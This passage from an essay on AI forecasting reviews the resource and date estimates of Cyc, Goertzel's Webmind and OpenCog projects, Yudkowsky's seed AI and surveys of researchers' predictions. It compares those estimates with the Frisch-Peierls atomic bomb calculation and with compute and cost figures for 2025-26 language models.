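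The secrecy makes Cyc harder to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because it was a closed system. Cyc may therefore have had abilities that outsiders never saw, but Cycorp sought customers for decades and had good reason to publish any result that showed general intelligence.

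Lenat was probably more confident when he designed Cyc than he later remembered. In 1995, eleven years after the work began, he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started it knowing they had "little chance of success", but could see no alternative. If so, Cyc was a long shot worth trying, and its failure does not show that starting it was a mistake. But the 1985 article, though it admits that the project might fail in some ways, calls Cyc a "beneficial juggernaut", and Lenat went on naming dates for the turning point long afterwards.

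He could also point to paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc's abilities and helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to explain why it had chosen each patient. In 2019 Lenat said that the clinic's project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in its knowledge base. If this is right, general knowledge did save work on a specialised job, as the 1985 plan had promised. But the figure is Lenat's own, and searching medical records is a much narrower task than handling any subject.

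Lenat published his last paper, written with Marcus, a month before he died in 2023. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that Cyc was often too slow, and that chatbots handled English better. But they argued that the chatbots of the time produced plausible statements whether or not they were true. They proposed combining the two, with Cyc checking a language model's statements and the model translating English into Cyc's logical language.

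Cyc's team had already asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3 mistakenly made the date the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair even this garbled translation, and that this might be easier than having Cyc translate open-ended English by itself. In 1995 Lenat had expected the hand-entered knowledge to make reading possible, but by 2023 he hoped a neural network would help Cyc read.

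## Did the first projects to call their goal AGI estimate any better?

In the late 1990s a few designers outside the big laboratories returned to the goal of general intelligence, which most researchers had set aside in the 1970s. One was Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and computer scientist. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) credits him with popularising the term AGI. He first called the goal "real AI", and by 2002 he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Voss had their own designs. Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Voss belonged to a small circle of futurists who, according to Muehlhauser, met on mailing lists and later supplied many of the forecasts on record.

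### Webmind

Goertzel and several friends founded a company in 1997 to build a thinking machine and sell it. In his design, a mind is a large population of small programs called agents, which look for patterns in one another and create new agents. Some agents found loose associations between ideas, and others used those associations to guide reasoning. A third group formed new concepts by a process like evolution, which the reasoning agents then evaluated.

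He first thought the machine would need new hardware, perhaps a biological computer that grew its own memory. He then learned that such hardware was probably at least two decades away. *Webmind's Digital Environment* recounts that he turned next to parallel supercomputers, which had "the great merit of already existing". He finally settled on ordinary computers linked by the internet. He switched based on what he could get, and gave no calculation of how much computing the design needed.

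In an early press release, Intelligenesis, as the company was first called, promised version 1.0 by the end of the year. Experiments then showed that the system would need billions of agents rather than a small set. In late 1999 the company's programmers in Brazil began rewriting the core from scratch. The company grew to 130 people, up to 50 of whom worked on the AI.

Goertzel described the result in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a week after the company closed. In early 2001 the team had got all the modules running together for the first time. The system had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. Faster computers would not have fixed the speed problem soon, since a 256-fold speed-up takes eight doublings, or 16 years at one doubling every two years. Goertzel expected to fix it in software,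 and one engineer had just rewritten the core of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines.

Webmind Inc. had scheduled completion of its system for mid-2002, but the company ran out of money when an investor withdrew. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) estimated that a first version would take 18 to 24 months if somebody funded it. He called the system "¾ finished", which can only have described the code, because the team had not yet got the system to learn language from experience in its simulated world, and the design relied on that. He compared his staff to engineers who had built the first rocket and only had to put on the nosecone. Rocket engineers can calculate from physics whether a rocket will fly, but Goertzel had no comparable theory to work from. He wrote that he had struggled for years to turn his ideas into a rigorous mathematical theory of the mind, and had failed.

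### Novamente, OpenCog and the price of a toddler

Goertzel's next company, Novamente, developed a successor to Webmind from 2001 and paid for it partly with commercial work such as data analysis. In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, released part of the code as an open-source project called OpenCog.

The design, CogPrime, keeps several kinds of memory in one shared network and gives each its own learning process. Probabilistic logic handles facts, for example, while an evolutionary method writes small programs for carrying out tasks. When one process gets stuck, it can convert its knowledge into another form so that a different process can work on the problem. Goertzel called this "cognitive synergy" and expected general intelligence to come from it.

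In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the Singularity being the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The New Atlantis (2009), in a sceptical report on a later talk, noted that he now had seven years left, and that the ten years had assumed people really tried. But if the ten years counted only years of serious effort, and he thought nobody had yet funded such an effort, he should still have had ten years left in 2009.

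He spelled out what a serious effort would be in a blog post, *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010). He wanted ten AI programmers, five people on infrastructure, five on robotics, five on virtual worlds, five in support roles and three to run the project:

33 people × $130,000 a year = $4.29 million a year

Hardware and an office brought the total to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. For that he expected an "AGI toddler", a system with a small child's common sense that people could then teach. He said it might take as few as three years or as many as eight. The payroll sum is easy to check, but he gave no breakdown of the tasks to show why the work needed 33 people or five years. Employing 33 people for five years comes to 165 person-years, close to the figure of 150 that Cyc's builders had published in 1985.

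His other estimates from this period differ widely:

| Date | Goal | People | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A program that converses and learns from experience | Not stated | Not stated | 18–24 months |
| 2010 | AGI toddler | 33 | $25 million | 5 years |
| Undated draft | AGI toddler | Not stated | $3 million | By 2015 |
| 2013 | Intelligence of a child of three to five | 80 | About $45 million | 5 years |
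| 2013 | Adult intelligence | 80 | $80 million, including the first stage | 8 years |

*AGI Toddler Project*, a draft by Goertzel and Yu, has the cheapest plan, for work based in Hong Kong. Lower pay explains part of the gap, but in 2010 Goertzel had expected a move abroad to cut the cost only to between $10 million and $13 million. The 2013 figures come from a proposal to one of the financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundations and include extra work such as analysing genetic data. Even so, the estimated cost of a toddler-like AI varied fifteenfold within a few years, although Goertzel said he had been refining the same design since about 1996.

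All the later plans assumed that computing was cheap. Goertzel (2013), in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative*, budgeted $300,000 a year for 1,000 rented servers at $25 a month each. That was less than 4 per cent of the plan's annual cost, a surprisingly small allowance given that Webmind had turned out to be hundreds of times too slow.

### Could more money have made the difference?

Goertzel's defence is that nobody ever paid for the full plan. In 2010 he had prospective funding for a handful of full-time staff for two years, along with some graduate students in Xiamen and whatever Novamente could spare from its commercial work. He estimated that about 40 per cent of CogPrime had been implemented, mostly the parts Novamente's customers could use, and warned that "40% of a brain doesn't yield 40% of the functionality of a whole brain". OpenCog's roadmap scheduled toddler-level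 characters for 2011–12 and full human-level AGI for 2019–21, and the project reached neither on time.

The defence is partly fair, since a project with a few staff is a poor test of a plan for 33 people. But Webmind had money for about three years, with up to 50 people working on the AI. In 2001, Goertzel wrote that there "wasn't really any way to speed up" the development of the thinking machine, because the team had to find out what would not work. By 2010 he thought this learning was mostly over and money was the main obstacle, though he still expected several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis.

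He argued that the whole design should work if its parts did, and that each part very probably would. But the chance that every part works falls quickly as the number of parts grows. The 2013 proposal divides the work among eleven teams. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of all eleven succeeding would be only 31 per cent. The teams' chances may well be linked, which could raise that figure. Even if every part worked, though, together they might not produce general intelligence.

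A sponsor could have tested the design for much less than $25 million by looking for cognitive synergy on a small scale. Researchers could have run the logic and the program-learning method separately and then together, on problems of increasing size. If the combination kept solving problems that neither part could solve alone, and its advantage grew with problem size, that would have been good evidence for further funding. If the advantage shrank, more staff would probably not have helped. Goertzel and Yu conceded in *From here to AGI* that the designs of the time were still "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

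Goertzel hoped for a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik did for space flight, but he saw that he needed the money to build it. The 2013 proposal did at least set yearly milestones, such as passing a three-year-old's version of an intelligence test in a game world by the third year. A sponsor could have stopped paying if the project missed them.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky planned to build a seed AI, a term he coined for a program that rewrites its own source code to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to rewrite it again. Its builders have to supply only the first version. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed to create one through open-source development that would spark a new AI industry. The target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". The plan included a new programming language, Flare, and an estimate of the cost of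 getting started. Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete after he helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives his more detailed design, which divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one before: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Like Minsky's 1961 list, the design specifies what kinds of thing a mind contains but not how much of each it needs.

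The seed idea makes the requirement depend heavily on one unknown number. Suppose the first rewrite improves the program by 10 points, and each later gain is *r* times the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − *r*) points. That limit is 20 points if *r* is 0.5 and 100 points if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, there is no limit. The same seed could therefore stall almost at once or become enormously capable, and nobody had measured *r* for a program like the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

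The available evidence was discouraging. Lenat's EURISKO had rewritten its own heuristics and then stopped producing new ideas. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, pointed out that attempts to build a self-improving system had failed consistently for half a century. Critics called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy".

In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that his project's seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". No such system appeared in that period. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, he later publicly called this kind of prediction an error and moved the institute from building AGI to warning about it.

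In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky described a more basic mistake than getting the date wrong. He had at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right, so he had left the choice of its goals off the list of things its builders needed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) added goals to the list and described design features for a benevolent machine. He later decided that he had still understood the problem too loosely to build anything safely. His estimate had therefore left out a requirement that called for new ideas and that he could not put a date on.

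Goertzel disagreed. Replying to a reader of his 2010 post, he called it "pretty fanciful" to expect theorists to solve this problem without building and experimenting with AGI systems.

### Voss's essentials

In a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, the entrepreneur Voss described what he considered the essentials of general intelligence. The main one was the ability to learn any subject, rather than existing knowledge of many. The machine had to learn on its own by interacting with the world, and adapt what it learned to its goals. These requirements are qualitative, so they don't show how large the machine or the team building it would have to be. Voss founded a company, Adaptive AI, to build such a system. The company's technology ended up handling telephone calls for businesses.

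Voss, whom Goertzel quotes, also offered a reason why nobody had succeeded yet. He said that 80 per cent of people in AI did not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funders pushed 80 per cent of the others into different work, and that 80 per cent of those who remained started from wrong ideas. That leaves 0.8 per cent of the field, and nearly all of those people lacked money.

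If this is right, decades of failure are weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because hardly anyone had tried properly. The first two steps are plausible, and a survey could check them. The third step depends on Voss already knowing which ideas were right. A rival designer could accept the same percentages and count Voss among those who were wrong.

### What they learned from the 1950s

The 2013 proposal says that early researchers lacked a comprehensive design and "greatly underestimated the problem", and adds, "we have learned that lesson". Goertzel had learned it in some ways. He tied most of his dates to funding, gave ranges, and allowed years for teaching the machine as well as programming it. He also refused to count success in one narrow field as progress toward a mind, because the best design for a part on its own is often not the best design for that part within a whole system.

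In other ways, these projects judged their progress much as earlier designers had. Late in 2000 Goertzel's team felt sure the design was complete, because they could go through any psychology textbook and explain how the system would account for each aspect of the mind. This was a longer version of the Dartmouth list, and it showed only that the design had a place for everything in the textbook. The 2013 proposal also called the step from child to adult "a smaller leap". Good had made a similar judgment in 1962, when he thought a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby.

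The main lesson Goertzel drew from his predecessors was that they had lacked the right design. He thought Japan's Fifth Generation project had failed because it lacked a theory of mind, and that the builders of the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, had designed good hardware but no mind to run on it.

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, doubted that a design could matter so much. He and Yudkowsky argued the point in an exchange that began in 2008, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thought that most progress, in AI as in the wider economy, comes from many small improvements and a large stock of knowledge, so he did not expect one team with a clever architecture to pull far ahead of everyone else. He cited Lenat's conclusion that programs like EURISKO had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that human brains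 are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet people can do vastly more, so a few design changes can matter a great deal.

Hanson's objection is serious for a plan like Goertzel's, which budgeted for programmers and left the machine to acquire nearly all its knowledge by itself. If knowledge is the most expensive part, the plan omitted its largest cost. Cyc only partly supports the objection, because even its huge store of knowledge was not enough for general AI.

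## How accurate have such forecasts been, and why are they hard to make?

Simon, Minsky, Good and Goertzel all predicted general AI by dates that passed without anyone building it. But these few well-known people may have been unusually wrong, so a fairer test needs forecasts from lesser-known researchers.

### What researchers expected in 1972

Michie reported the earliest known survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later.

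No such system existed by 2022, when the fifty years ended, so nearly six in ten respondents had been too optimistic. Even so, the respondents were much more cautious than the founders' famous lines suggest. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median answer of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. She counts 63 respondents, compared with only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts. The belief that early researchers always expected thinking machines in twenty years therefore depends on a few public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than private ones.

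The survey was crude. It seems to have offered only about five answers, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have picked fifty, and it apparently had no question about how sure people were. *Michie Survey*, a page by Grace's research group, AI Impacts, adds that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

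Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a longer record. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of these forecasts, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the other 33.

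The dates varied widely. Excluding those beyond 2100, Armstrong and colleagues give a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years for the experts and 27 for the non-experts. Some of this spread is unavoidable because people made the forecasts over six decades. For example, two people who said "in twenty years", one in 1960 and the other in 2010, named dates fifty years apart.

Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

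One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is convenient. It is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong before retirement. People may also choose twenty because it is a round number and they have no basis for a calculation. The data do not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

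Armstrong and Sotala concede that the experts could still have been more accurate than the non-experts, since the similarity shows only that both groups gave the same sorts of answer. Journalists may also have got their answers by interviewing experts.

Muehlhauser objects that the sample is narrow. He sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, the circle of futurists that included Yudkowsky, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to each other regularly do not form their opinions independently. The people who searched for the forecasts also worked with an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and might have found different forecasts if they had known different people. They found only three individual forecasts from the years between 1971 and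 1992, two of them by Moravec.

This is a strong objection to treating "twenty years away" as a general rule of AI forecasting. That forecast may have been a habit of people who liked to make predictions, and the 1972 poll suggests most working researchers did not share it. Experts as a group may still lean toward early dates because, as AI Impacts notes, people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

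### When progress outran the forecasts

Bar-Hillel's claim that machines would never translate well was an early forecast that was too pessimistic. Such errors have become common since about 2021. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Progress was much faster than they expected, and it was again faster than predicted in a follow-up contest for 2023.

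A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events of many kinds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, organisers compared the forecasts with what happened. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given this a chance of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four questions about AI, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The participants expected too much, however, of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

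The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions. In Steinhardt's follow-up contest, however, experts had underestimated progress even more than the other forecasters, so there is no reliable rule about which group to trust.

Surveys of AI researchers also show that a good forecasting record can be short-lived. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. They had put six milestones too early and six too late, so their errors were balanced. In 2022 a mostly different group answered the same questions. Nine milestones came earlier than this group expected, and none came later. The group predicted that a program would play poker at championship level in 2027, although one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met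 five milestones that the group had placed four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that both groups went by what sounded reasonable, so they gave a fairly hard task about the same number of years whenever someone asked. Forecasters who do this look prescient if a breakthrough happens to arrive on schedule, but those who give the same answer six years later look foolish. The typical predicted date was three years later in the second survey than in the first. It would have been the same if researchers had stuck to their dates, and six years later if they had always predicted the same number of years ahead.

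Similar questions could get very different answers depending on their wording. In the 2016 survey, the median answer was 2061 when respondents were asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when they were asked about every *occupation*.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2023 the median answer to the question about tasks was 2047. That was 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular, but it was also 13 years earlier than the 2022 answer. If researchers always predicted the same number of years ahead, the date would have moved one year later, so they seem to have changed their minds. Nobody can yet check whether the new dates are more accurate, and Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts have been resolved to show how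 much confidence the field's forecasters deserve.

People have done better on narrow questions about the near future. The research group Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made about a year in advance. Most of them reported some experience in AI.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
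| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

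The forecasters came very close on two of the five benchmarks and missed badly only on Cybench. They did much worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. This is surprising because half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, also found errors in both directions in forecasts on 69 questions from a forecasting website. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and showed no overall bias.

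AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so nobody can correct one just by doubling or halving it. The recent surprises don't show that the founders were right, because most of them involve particular tests, and a program can pass a test years earlier than forecast without being able to do everything else people do.

### Why experts judge this badly

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed the conditions under which experts tend to judge well. They do better when problems repeat, when they can divide a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, and when they get feedback. Armstrong and Sotala consider feedback one of the most important conditions, especially if it comes quickly. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right about rain, and do so thousands of times over a career, whereas a researcher who predicted in 1960 that a thinking machine was twenty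 years away had to wait until 1980 to check that one forecast. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts of when AI will arrive clearly meet only one of Shanteau's conditions, that people expect some errors.

The recent results fit this account, because benchmark scores come out every few months and forecasters can see a trend and correct their mistakes. Even then, human judgement may add little. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, although the formula was helped by the many questions about things that change slowly. Experts can often improve their predictions by writing their criteria down as a simple model and using its answer instead of their own. Forecasters in 1960 could have plotted the speed of computers, but they had no measure of general intelligence to compare it with.

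Designers who forecast their own work are also prone to the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Armstrong and colleagues, citing a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, write that managers are often good at estimating the length of a project if they are not directly involved in it. Lenat was directly involved in Cyc, which took thirteen times its published labour estimate, and Goertzel was working on Webmind when he called it three-quarters finished.

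The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to base the estimate on how long similar projects took. This would have helped Lenat and Goertzel only a little, because nobody had finished a similar project. They could have inferred from the record that ten years was probably too short, but not whether to expect forty years or four hundred. The planning fallacy also can't explain the recent forecasts that predicted slower progress than occurred, since most of those forecasters were not predicting their own projects.

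### Waiting for ideas

The distinction between grind and insight explains much of the remaining difficulty. Armstrong and Sotala use video games as an example of grind. Making a game is creative work, and studios often release one late, but their predicted release dates are seldom wildly wrong because they have made games before.

Insight is much harder to predict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a design is missing one idea, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will have it. The average wait is twenty years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the idea comes within about two years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than about forty-five. Even a forecaster who knew the yearly chance exactly would have to give a range that wide.

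Designers of general AI did not know how many ideas were missing, whereas someone trying to solve a famous mathematical problem can at least state exactly what is missing. Suppose each idea has a 5 per cent chance of being found each year. If any one of four ideas is enough, the average wait is between five and six years. If the design needs all four, and people can find each one only after the one before, the average wait is eighty years.

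Many forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection avoided the difficulty of predicting new insights by estimating when hardware would match the brain. They often gave no argument that sustained work would be enough without such insights.

### Judging old forecasts

Hindsight bias can distort how people grade old forecasts. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was bound to happen and that people at the time should have seen it coming. To avoid this, Armstrong and colleagues judged the Dartmouth plan by what people knew in 1955. They also warn that forecasters unconsciously change their memories to make themselves seem right, so what they wrote at the time is more reliable than what they remember later. Simon's 1957 speech is therefore better evidence than his 1994 account of it.

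Hindsight can also make a critic look better or worse than he was. By 1993, Crevier could see that symbolic programs had run into many of the problems Dreyfus described. Someone who first reads Dreyfus today, after using a language model, may mostly notice his claim that digital computers could never handle everyday language.

### A bomb nobody had built

Physicists also estimated what an atomic bomb would require before one existed. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated how much uranium-235, the rarer and more easily split form of uranium, a bomb would need.

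When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, it releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to continue. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes, and above a certain size, the critical mass, the reaction keeps growing. Peierls derived a formula for this mass in 1939. To use it, a physicist needed a few measured quantities, including the fission cross section, which is in effect the size of the nucleus as a target for neutrons.

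Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 0.6 kilograms. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the correct figure for a bare sphere as 46 kilograms. They had taken the fission cross section to be 10 barns (a unit of area), when the best modern value is 1.2. Because mass depends on the cube of the radius, a sphere about four times too narrow was 77 times too light.

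This was a far bigger error than the factor of ten that Minsky allowed for in his count of facts, but James Chadwick, who led British nuclear physics, soon caught it. He remembered an American measurement on natural uranium. Scaling it up to allow for the small fraction that is uranium-235 gives a cross section of about 0.4 barns. He suspected that this was too low, because the nucleus has an area of about 1.7 barns, and he did not expect the cross section to be larger than that. The true value is between these two figures. He and Frisch started measuring it in Liverpool, and *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes how American physicists revised their estimate of the critical mass in 1942 after more accurate measurements.

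Frisch and Peierls's estimate was useful despite the error because they had good reason to think that the design would work. In the terms used for AI designs, they were wrong about the resources *R*, but *D* could reach *C*. Their formula also showed which quantities to measure next. The main decision did not depend on the exact answer, since an aircraft could carry 46 kilograms of uranium as easily as 0.6. In 1941 James Chadwick told American visitors that there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction if somebody could supply pure uranium-235. Separating enough of it became the main challenge in building the uranium bomb, and the formula could not be used to estimate what that would cost.

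Knowing the physics did not guarantee a good estimate either. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) says that Heisenberg, a leading physicist in Germany's wartime project, gave estimates at different times that ranged from ten kilograms to several tons. He had apparently never been interested in a precise value.

Early AI researchers had no formula for calculating the size of a mind from measured quantities. The arithmetic of search came closest, but they could not use it to work out how much searching a good rule of thumb would avoid. Moravec had to guess how to scale his figure for the retina up to the whole brain. Moore's law described the growth in available computing power but gave no estimate of the amount needed. Researchers later found scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, but they fitted these laws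 to models they had already built.

Michie wrote in 1973 that an objective basis for predicting the field's progress was "lacking at present", so he could report only opinions. Even if Minsky's count of facts had been 77 times too low, nobody in 1968 could have said what to measure to show the error.

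## What have general-purpose systems turned out to need?

By 2026 anyone could check the early figures against working systems. Large language models write programs, translate, answer questions in most subjects and hold conversations. They are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Developers measure the training text in tokens, words or pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word.

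### What the models of 2025 and 2026 use

The companies with the strongest models publish few figures about them, while laboratories that let anyone download their models publish more. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from two Chinese laboratories, each report the size of the model and of its training text. Kimi (2026) announced a larger model, K3, which still trailed the best closed models of that summer. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives figures for a French model.

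| Model | Parameters | Parameters active per token | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | No figure here |
| Mistral Large 4, 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | No figure here |

All four models use only a small part of their network at a time. K3, for example, divides most of its parameters into 896 groups called experts and activates 16 of them for each token. A model therefore needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, but the amount of arithmetic it does depends only on how many are active.

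To run the model, a computer does about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the sums are:

Running: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 10¹¹ operations per token

Training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total

Both sums leave out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

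Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing the training compute by what one chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. Their chip can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it averages a quarter of that and rents for $2 an hour, DeepSeek's run would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost $22 million. Across their ranges for efficiency and rent, the cost could be from $12 million to $55 million.

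The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some fifty times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that it used 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. But Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. For several other closed models, Epoch AI had to infer the training compute from test scores. Those estimates can't be used to work out how much computing a given ability needs, because making them already required assuming an answer.

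The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share spent on final runs was also low at two Chinese companies, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Finding a method that works therefore costs billions of dollars, although repeating it may cost tens of millions. Early designers who estimated only the cost of the finished machine left out the larger cost of working out how to build it.

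According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop models in 2025 and another $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company had about 5,300 employees that September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), though many of them don't build models.

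### The early figures beside the current ones

The comparison needs a few conversions. K3 stores each parameter in four bits. American consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since the early 1960s. Stating one fact takes roughly twenty tokens, and fifty tokens a second is an ordinary speed for a model writing an answer.

| Early estimate | Converted | Current figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
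| Turing, 1950: 10⁹ binary digits | 125 megabytes | K3: 2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 1.1 × 10¹³ bits | About 11,000 times too low |
| Turing, 1950: 60 people for 50 years | 3,000 person-years | Anthropic: 5,300 staff | Seven months' work for one company, but of a different kind |
| Minsky, 1968: 1 million elements of knowledge | 20 million tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 trillion training tokens | 1.6 million times as much text, but text is not a count of facts |
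| Good, 1962: $500 million | $5.5 billion | OpenAI's research computing in 2024: $5 billion | Close |
| Good, 1965: $100 billion | About $1 trillion | The same $5 billion | About 200 times too high |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ instructions per second, to run | No change | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 5 × 10¹²; K3: 10¹³ | 10 to 20 times too high |
| Training compute | None of the four estimated it | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 10²⁵; Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ | Missing |

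K3 is a harsh comparison for Turing, whose estimate was only for a machine that could play the imitation game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute typed tests in which an interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time. They told the models to adopt a humanlike persona. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time. Turing had forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, so both models did better than he expected. Llama's 405 billion parameters fill 6.5 × 10¹² bits at sixteen bits each. A smaller model might also pass, so by this test Turing's figure was at most about 6,500 times too low. The range he quoted for the whole brain, 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, includes the right answer, and his mistake was to cut it down.

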